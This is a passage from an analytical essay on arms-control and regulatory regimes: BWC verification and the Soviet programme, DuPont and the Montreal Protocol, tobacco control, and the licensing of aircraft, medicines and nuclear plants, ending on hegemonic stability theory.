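The Soviet Union showed that, without inspections, a state could join the BWC and still run a large biological weapons programme. It was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the treaty in 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat to develop biological weapons, officially as an organisation that made drugs and vaccines. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce run as high as 60,000. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found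 the explanation plausible.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Vaynman and Volpe's measures do not explain why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons don't, because both technologies get the same scores for the period since 1953. Military and civilian versions of each are hard to tell apart, and each has few uses in armies and many in civilian industry. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biology in the "dead zone" and chemistry among the technologies that inspections can handle.

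Quantity may be a better explanation. An army needs many tonnes of gas, and a stockpile of that size is hard to hide or remove before inspectors arrive. Bacteria multiply, so a state can keep a small sample and grow what it needs in a vaccine plant's fermenters. Finding no stockpile therefore proves less about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

It is uncertain whether inspectors would have caught the Soviet programme. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came away more convinced that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but Pasechnik had told them what to look for. UN inspectors in Iraq had much more access than any BWC protocol would have given them, yet Coe and Vaynman write that most of the country's biological weapons programme stayed hidden until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Chemical weapons inspections are fallible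 too, since the OPCW could never confirm that Assad's government had declared everything it had.

The BWC's grade is "partial". No government now admits to having biological weapons, and the treaty gave the United States and Britain grounds to press Moscow to end its programme. The Soviet violation is a serious exception. It is unclear how far the treaty changed what other countries did. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, before negotiators finished the text.

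### Regimes that held without inspectors

Several agreements have lasted for years without formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth note that states can often rely on their own intelligence, but may need formal verification for weapons that can be developed in secret. Vaynman and Volpe found eight types of weapon, including warships, machine guns and lasers, that states limited without any joint monitoring.

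Some of these weapons were hard to hide. In 1932 the British Admiralty saw no need to inspect the number of ships or the size of their guns, because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Small breaches of the tonnage limits might go unnoticed, but the Admiralty expected to detect any large excess. A battleship also took years to build, so rivals had time to respond. The Washington Naval Treaty ended when Japan openly gave notice, which inspections would not have prevented.

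Rules on the use of a weapon need fewer inspectors than rules on its possession. An army can make gas in secret, but the victims will know if it is used on them. Someone may still have to prove who was responsible, as in Syria, where Assad's government denied every attack. The ban on blinding lasers is even easier to keep, because armies had little wish to use them. The United States and the Soviet Union never signed a treaty banning anti-satellite weapons because they could not agree on how to verify it. Both still stopped testing the weapons in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union kept the system it had.

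The Mine Ban Treaty has no standing inspectorate either. Members report each year on their stockpiles and minefields, and campaign groups publish their own findings. Mines are small, so a government could probably hide some. But a hidden stockpile of mines would not change the outcome of a war as quickly as a hidden nuclear weapon could, so other members can tolerate more doubt about compliance.

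Of the regimes graded so far, only the blinding-laser ban is rated durable, and it has no inspectors. The CWC, which has hundreds of staff, is rated only partial. This doesn't show that inspections are useless, because governments insist on them mainly when cheating would be both tempting and easy to hide, so treaties with inspectors tend to cover weapons that are harder to control. The BWC is the main agreement that left such a weapon without inspectors, and one of its founding members broke it from the start.

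## When do companies accept limits on their own products?

Chemical weapons inspectors spend much of their time in private factories, and the factories' owners supported the treaty that allows the inspections. Companies more often oppose restrictions on what they sell. The best-documented exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. DuPont, the American company that dominated the market for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), fought regulation for more than ten years and then backed the protocol, which led to the end of the CFC business.

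### DuPont's change of mind

General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s. The chemicals were non-toxic and cheap, and manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, clean electronic parts and make insulating foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that by the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

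In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Its customers acted sooner, starting with Johnson Wax, which said in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its sprays. Other brands followed, and the American government then banned most aerosol uses. European governments rejected such a ban, and DuPont learned how expensive it was to obey a rule that did not bind its rivals. American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, and the resulting spare capacity kept them from raising prices in real terms for more than a decade.

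The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived pressure for regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Steed also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. That September DuPont announced that it supported international limits. It then backed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut by 2000, over a faster phase-out that would apply only in the United States.

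DuPont did not yet support a full phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic" cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company. Later that month an international panel, with McFarland as its only industry member, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

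Heckert credited the science, and another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already worked out the commercial side in 1986. CFCs were a commodity that DuPont had to sell to large customers at a discount. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could afford the plants to make them. Buyers would tolerate the price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

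A simple example shows why DuPont needed a rule to profit from CFC substitutes. Suppose a company sells 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at a profit of 5 cents a kilogram, or $5 million. It could make a substitute that earns $1 a kilogram but costs customers several times more.

| What happens | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| No rule, and the company keeps selling CFCs | $5 million |
| The company stops on its own, and customers buy CFCs from its rivals | $0 |
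| A ban binds every producer, and the company sells 40,000 tonnes of the substitute | $40 million |

If the new plants cost $300 million, the extra $35 million a year takes almost nine years to repay them. The company will therefore support a ban on the old chemical but resist an early ban on the new one, as DuPont did.

The DuPont example includes two conditions for industry support: the company can sell a replacement, and the rule also binds its rivals. A third condition is relief from lawsuits or from laws that differ from place to place. By the mid-1970s Oregon had banned CFC sprays, New York required warning labels, and a dozen states were considering bills. A single treaty was easier to plan for, but a federal law could have solved that problem too. Concern about differing state laws therefore explains less of DuPont's behaviour than its rivals and expected profits do.

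### Did substitutes or regulation come first?

According to one account of the Montreal Protocol, governments could ban CFCs because industry already had replacements. DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s. In 1986, European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because of a technical breakthrough. The case for a phase-out became much stronger once the industry conceded that substitutes could be ready within five years.

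On the opposite account, the threat of regulation created the substitutes. The replacements found in the 1970s were too toxic or too expensive to sell, and DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price. Development sped up again only when limits looked likely. Some of the best replacements didn't come from the chemical companies. DuPont had hoped to sell electronics firms a new solvent, but they switched to water-based cleaning or processes that needed no cleaning. One firm's environmental manager explained that a ban was coming sooner or later, and that it was better for the firm to switch at its own pace.

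The evidence is stronger for the second account, if "substitute" means a product that customers can buy. Research had shown that replacements were possible, which made a treaty less frightening, but companies turned them into products because they expected a treaty. Predictions of hardship were unreliable. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFC use by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry warnings. By 1991 the company was urging the American government to phase out CFCs faster, and President George H. W. Bush set a deadline of the end of 1995.

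The CFC case doesn't show that regulation can produce a substitute for every product, because chemists knew roughly what a replacement would look like and the remaining work was mostly testing and engineering.

### Trade limits and the fund

A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have kept making cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer. The treaty made this less attractive by banning members from importing CFCs from non-members, starting in 1990. From 1993, it also banned CFC exports to non-members and imports of their listed goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

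Barrett's model helps show how such rules work. In the earlier example, only four of the ten countries joined, because joining would have left each of the others worse off by 2.5. If an outsider also loses 0.5 in trade for every member (ignoring what the members lose), the penalty with four members is 2, which is still less than 2.5. With six members it is 3, so every remaining country does better by joining. Trade limits can therefore turn a small treaty into a universal one, but only after enough countries have joined. Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol dealt with this by delaying its entry into force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

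Threats to restrict trade are often hard to believe, because carrying them out also hurts the countries that make them. The Montreal Protocol's threat was more believable because companies in its member countries gained from keeping out foreign CFCs.

Trade limits alone would have been a poor way to win over developing countries. Industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of CFCs, and developing countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund to pay the added cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But the richer countries refused to make their companies license the new technology, so DuPont and the other large producers kept control of it. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members agreed in November 2026 on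 $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

### What the Montreal Protocol achieved

In 1990 and again in 1992, governments tightened the original 50 per cent cut. The tighter rules required industrialised countries to stop producing CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

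The ozone layer recovers slowly because the chemicals that deplete it stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that, under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

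The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. Unusually strong winds circling Antarctica made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at the peak they reached in 2000.

The treaty also leaves a gap by exempting ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are holding recovery back. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such leaks and space debris could delay recovery by up to a decade.

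The Montreal Protocol is graded "durable". By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the American cut in aerosols. DuPont expected use to keep rising by several per cent a year, so the baseline without a treaty was continued growth. Industrial countries might have acted alone, as Barrett argues, but that would not have stopped production from moving elsewhere. The exemption for chemicals used as raw materials limits what the treaty can achieve, but companies that use the exemption are not breaking the rules.

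### The missing CFC-11

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should fall as the stock shrinks.

Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma helped locate the source. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, combined the stations' frequent air measurements with computer simulations of the atmosphere. When CFC-11 spikes at a station, the simulation shows where the air came from, and researchers can use many such readings to estimate how much each region emits. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global rise, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, which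 can escape when factories make CFC-11, were also high there, and this pointed to new production as well as new use.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, obtained evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Factory owners told its researchers that they knew the chemical was illegal but used it because it was cheap, UPI (2018) reported. Unlike DuPont, these firms bought the chemicals and did not sell the replacement, so the higher price that made the treaty attractive to DuPont gave them a reason to cheat.

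According to EIA, China's government began enforcement actions, and the country's plastics association called on companies to boycott illegal ingredients. Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline* reports that global emissions were close to their 2008–2012 average by 2019, and that reductions in eastern China explained about 60 per cent of the fall. The breach does not lower the treaty's grade, because China acted once others had exposed it.

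Luck played a part, because the two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. The University of Bristol notes that eastern China accounted for only part of the extra emissions, and nobody has fully located the rest. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) urged governments to close such gaps. In November 2026 the treaty's members again failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade.

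### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors and drug companies did not

The American Chemical Manufacturers Association advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) for years, helped test inspection methods in real plants, and lobbied the US Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the CWC restricts trade with non-members and has banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with them since 2000. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed outside the treaty.

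Drug and biotechnology companies took the opposite position on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Their main American trade group, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits and wanted inspectors to come only if there was specific evidence of a violation.

| | Chemical companies and the CWC | Drug and biotechnology companies and the BWC draft |
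|---|---|---|
| Trade | Staying outside meant losing some exports | No comparable ban on trade with outsiders |
| Secrets | Many inspected plants made bulk chemicals by well-known methods | A rival could grow a stolen microbe and learn about drugs years before their sale |
| Reputation | Inspections could help an industry that the public linked with poison gas and industrial accidents | A visit might suggest that a maker of medicines was making germ weapons |

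The difference in secrecy is real but easy to overstate. Britain and several other countries held practice visits at biological plants and concluded that companies could protect their secrets, for example by covering equipment or refusing to hand over samples. The trade rules seem more important, because companies stood to lose business under the CWC if their government didn't join, and the BWC draft created no such risk.

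Companies' resistance made it easier for Washington to refuse the draft, but it was only part of the reason the draft failed. When the Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, American officials argued that visits would not catch cheats and could expose the country's defences against biological attack, as well as company secrets. The governments of Britain, Germany and Switzerland, which also had large drug industries, were willing to continue the talks.

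### An industry with little else to sell

Cigarette companies had no harmless replacement that would earn similar profits. For decades they disputed the evidence that smoking kills and promoted "light" cigarettes that were no safer. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that they also paid for research that presented tobacco control as a threat to jobs and tax revenue, an argument that appealed to finance and agriculture ministries.

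The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, treats the industry as an opponent. Its Article 5.3 requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 add that officials should make their dealings with the industry transparent, and extend the rule to organisations and individuals working on the industry's behalf. The WHO also publishes its own tobacco statistics, so health ministries no longer have to rely on the industry's. The ozone treaty took a very different approach, with a DuPont scientist sitting on the panel whose findings led to a faster phase-out.

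The convention's effect on smoking is less clear. The number of tobacco users worldwide peaked in 2018, and supporters credit the convention with part of the decline. But Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues found in 2019 that the fall in global cigarette consumption had not sped up after governments adopted the convention. Smoking was already falling in many rich countries, and the researchers found that consumption in poorer ones was higher than earlier trends would have predicted.

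American cigarette companies sometimes accepted limits when they stood to gain from them. In 1997 they agreed to advertising restrictions, federal regulation and payments of $368.5 billion in exchange for protection from many lawsuits. When a Senate bill raised the cost to $516 billion and removed most of that protection, the companies opposed it, and it failed in 1998. The price and the protection changed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Later Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to take customers from Marlboro, the leading brand.

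E-cigarettes and heated tobacco may now give the industry something else to sell. The WHO article argues that companies use these products to expand the nicotine market and improve their image while still selling cigarettes. There is good evidence that e-cigarettes help some people stop smoking, so they can benefit health even if the companies' motives are commercial. The comparison with DuPont is still weak, because DuPont stopped making CFCs and the large tobacco companies still sell cigarettes.

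### Is industry support a form of capture?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which later writers call regulatory capture. Falkner (2005) asks whether corporations gained pervasive or even "hegemonic" influence over ozone policy, and some evidence suggests they did. The large producers kept their technology, while small producers in developing countries lost the most from the switch to complex new chemicals. In May 2017, executives of Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, met the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency to discuss the company's new coolants. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours wanted the agency's help to promote these coolants and hold back more environmentally friendly options.

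Maxwell and Briscoe defend such alliances, which they call coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Companies in the same industry stand to gain or lose different amounts from a rule, so a government can split the opposition by winning the support of those likely to gain. A rule that profits a company can still serve the public if it reduces the harm and doesn't block better products. The CFC phase-out met both conditions, because it removed the chemicals and left users free to choose water-based cleaning over anything DuPont made. The help that Chemours reportedly sought would have blocked better products.

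American lawmakers also worked with DuPont without giving it everything it wanted. In 1990 Congress limited hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less damaging substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. It also taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. DuPont had backed this too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

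## What made the licensing of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants work?

American airlines and aircraft makers asked for regulation in the 1920s because they were struggling to win customers without it. They had no other product to sell, unlike DuPont, which backed limits on CFCs because it expected to profit from the replacements. The archivist Charles Downs writes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* that the first airlines faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, many people feared chaos as unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots filled the skies. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation, with some exaggeration, "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government".

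Congress introduced licensing for aircraft in 1926, for new medicines in 1938 and for privately owned nuclear plants in 1954.

### How licensing works

Licensing needs an applicant whom the authority can identify and hold responsible, a product defined precisely enough that everyone knows what the licence covers, and a test that predicts harm. The authority decides before anyone uses the product, monitors it afterwards and can withdraw the licence.

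| | Aircraft | Medicines | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Manufacturer | Drug company | Electricity company |
| Product | One design | One drug, at stated doses and for stated uses | One plant on one site |
| Test | Ground and flight tests, and calculations of failure rates | Trials in animals, then in people | Tests of parts, and analysis of possible accidents |
| Decision before use | Certificates for the design and for each aircraft | Approval before sale | Permits to build and to operate |
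| Monitoring | Defect reports and accident investigations | Reports of side effects, and further studies | Inspectors based at the plant |
| Withdrawal | Grounding | Removal from the market | Order to shut down |

Monitoring matters because no test finds every danger. It works best when the people who monitor a product have no stake in its approval. Downs notes that the 1926 law made one agency responsible both for aviation safety and for investigating accidents its own work might have helped cause. Congress later gave the investigations to an independent body.

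### Aircraft

An American aircraft manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. The company and the FAA settle which rules apply, and the company then shows that the design meets them. An airliner's wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

Test flights alone can't show that an airliner is safe enough. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), so the whole fleet would take about 13 years to fly a billion. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often a combination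 of failures would destroy the aircraft. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This assumes that the two fail independently, and many such calculations also assume that the pilots will respond correctly.

An aircraft must also be acceptable in every country it flies to. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the country where an aircraft is registered certifies it, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets international minimum standards. ICAO's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* quotes Article 33 of the convention, which obliges other members to recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it meet those standards. Recognition spares airlines a separate approval in each country, and it gives governments a reason to keep their own standards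 up.

Flying has become much safer. One passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study*. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing found that the fatal accident rate for jets fell by 60 per cent from the previous decade to the latest. It left out the Air India crash of June 2025, whose cause was still undetermined. Including it would raise the latest decade's count only from 31 fatal accidents to 32.

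It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from licensing. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits the new technology in each generation of aircraft, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. But regulators made airlines install some of that technology, such as systems that warn pilots of an impending collision. Comparing countries gives better evidence. MIT News reports that in 2018–2022 the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the countries with the worst records than in those with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same models, so aircraft design can't explain most of the gap. Supervision of airlines, crews and airports probably explains part of it, though poorer countries also have older aircraft and less equipment on the ground.

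### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled.

Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor's reading because it assumed that airline pilots, most of whom did not know that MCAS existed, would quickly correct any malfunction. The assumption in federal guidelines was that they would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result "catastrophic".

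The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt "undue pressure". Four of the authorised employees knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. Boeing was not required to share the result.

The committee's staff blamed excessive delegation and regulatory capture. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, was less critical of delegation. It noted that most authorities delegate, and that the extent of delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe if the authority stays involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The evidence fits this narrower criticism better, since American aviation had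 become very safe while the FAA was delegating. But an authority can't supervise work on a danger it hasn't been told about, and in 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose information about such dangers.

The experts also found gaps in the rules. The FAA had certified the MAX as a modified version of a 1967 design, so Boeing did not have to reassess parts that the changes did not affect. MCAS became more powerful during certification, but Boeing did not update all the safety documents. The experts warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

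Monitoring failed as well. The day before the first crash, MCAS repeatedly pushed the same aircraft's nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the electric motor it was using. The captain did not report the fix, so the next crew did not know about it. After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

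The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and later did the same for the 787. It fully restored that authority in July 2026, after an eight-month review (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In October it certified the larger 737 MAX 10 after years of delay, and that certification triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

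American aviation licensing is graded "durable" because manufacturers still can't sell an airliner until it passes certification. Regulators also corrected the flight-control fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, but only after a second crash had killed everyone on board.

### Medicines

Engineers can calculate what a broken pump will do to an aircraft, but chemists can't reliably predict from a molecule what it will do to a patient. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it without testing its safety. About 100 people died. The government could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant it should have contained alcohol.

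A 1938 US law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and let them sell it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, began delaying the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for better evidence, partly because of reports of nerve damage. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide also caused severe birth defects, which Kelsey had not known. About 10,000 children were affected, mostly in other countries. Her delay protected American patients because the burden of proof was on the company.

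In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to prove with "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that their drugs work. Safety and efficacy are hard to judge separately, because doctors accept severe side effects from a drug that cures cancer but not from one that does nothing.

Companies produce the evidence in stages, so that only a few people take a drug while little is known about it:

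- After animal tests, phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose.
- Phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works and for common side effects.
- Phase 3 usually assigns several hundred to several thousand patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Because chance decides who gets which, any large difference between the groups probably comes from the drug.

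About nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 trials never reach the market, but even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, there is only about a 26 per cent chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will include at least one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Once a million people take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them. A small increase in a common illness can be even harder to notice. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

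Proof of efficacy also takes time and money. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year afterwards. He used the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the law, and attributed essentially all of the fall to the law. He also argued that few ineffective drugs had been on sale before 1962, because sales of new drugs had not dropped as they would have if doctors had found that many of them didn't work. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

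Later work challenged both parts of this argument. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of efficacy in the 1960s. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the 1962 law, perhaps a shortage of promising chemicals, therefore caused much of the decline. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had tightened its safety checks after thalidomide, but the larger American decline still suggests that the law substantially reduced the number of new drugs per dollar of research.

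The FDA's review of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 is strong evidence against Peltzman's other claim. It found that about 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products did not work for any of their stated uses. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years without noticing, because patients often recover on their own. Peltzman's count of new drugs therefore overstates what patients lost, since some of the drugs that never reached the market would have been useless.

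### Nuclear power

A company can test a drug on 3,000 people, but it can't test a reactor's safety systems by causing thousands of meltdowns. Nuclear regulators instead identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely each failure is and require several independent barriers against a release of radiation. In 1975 an American government study estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of its core melting. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when American commercial reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years in total. An accident that early was very unlikely if the estimate was right.

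A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, where the operators made a similar mistake but recovered. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the company did not warn them in time.

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation but threatened the whole industry, because another one could have led the government to close every plant. *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the system that followed, takes its title from this shared risk. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other plants spend about two weeks at a site and give it a rating. INPO doesn't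 publish the ratings, but it announces them at meetings of the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums. INPO also circulates reports of faults. Before the accident, an Ohio plant's operators and their supplier had failed to do this.

Nuclear companies listened to INPO partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing authority, could close a plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's leaders left.

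American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, about one by 1990 and fewer than one a year since. They produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. No other American commercial plant has had a core melt. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Competition between electricity companies gave owners another reason to run plants well, but it came mainly in the late 1990s, after most of the fall in shutdowns.

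Critics say licensing made reactors so expensive that companies stopped building them. New rules often forced changes to half-built plants, and until 1989 a company needed a second licence after finishing construction. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially, largely because local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning.

Licensing was only part of the reason, though. Electricity demand had slowed and interest rates had risen before Three Mile Island, and companies cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in containment building costs. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which received combined licences to build and operate in 2012, still cost more than twice the original estimate. South Korea also licenses its reactors,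 but it reported that construction costs fell as it repeated the same designs.

### How much depends on the test?

All three industries have large companies that are easy to find and that would be badly hurt by losing a licence. Licensing also needed something different in each industry. Airliners cross borders, so governments had to recognise each other's certificates. Patients may recover without treatment, so drug regulators needed randomised trials. An accident at one nuclear plant could close the others, which gave the companies a reason to inspect each other's plants.

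The 737 MAX crashes and the Three Mile Island accident help separate the effect of testability from that of the other parts of licensing, which were present in both cases: a known applicant, a defined product, a licensing decision before use and an authority that could withdraw permission. The accidents happened because the safety analysis had relied on people responding correctly to a confusing failure. Better tests of how pilots and operators respond to such failures could have revealed the problem in advance.

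But nuclear power also shows that licensing can work when a full test is impossible. Regulators instead required wide safety margins and constant inspection, and the safety record improved. This approach is expensive, because a regulator that can't measure a danger precisely has to guard against much more than may be necessary. A good test lets the regulator approve safe products and reject dangerous ones at a lower cost.

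Regulators also improved all three systems by learning from failures that testing had missed. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people and the Three Mile Island accident killed no one immediately, but regulators had time after each failure to change the rules before the next one. Licensing would be much less reliable for a product whose first serious failure could not be contained.

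## Does a regime need a great power behind it?

An aircraft maker obeys its regulator because the regulator can ground its planes. No authority has similar power over sovereign states, so some scholars argue that a dominant state, or hegemon, has to enforce the rules instead. In the 1970s the economist Charles Kindleberger and the political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner used this idea to explain the history of world trade. Trade was open when Britain led the world economy in the late nineteenth century and when the United States led it after 1945, but not between the world wars, when Britain was unable to lead and the United States was unwilling. Their explanation became known as hegemonic stability theory.

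### Paying for a regime and punishing defectors

In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) describe two versions of the theory. In Kindleberger's, every country benefits from a stable economy, but small countries leave the effort to others, and only a hegemon gains enough to supply stability by itself. Gilpin and Krasner put more weight on power. In their version, the hegemon wants open trade because trade makes it richer and stronger, and it can reward or compel countries that would rather stay out. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) calls these strands "benevolent" and "coercive" and warns that they have different implications.

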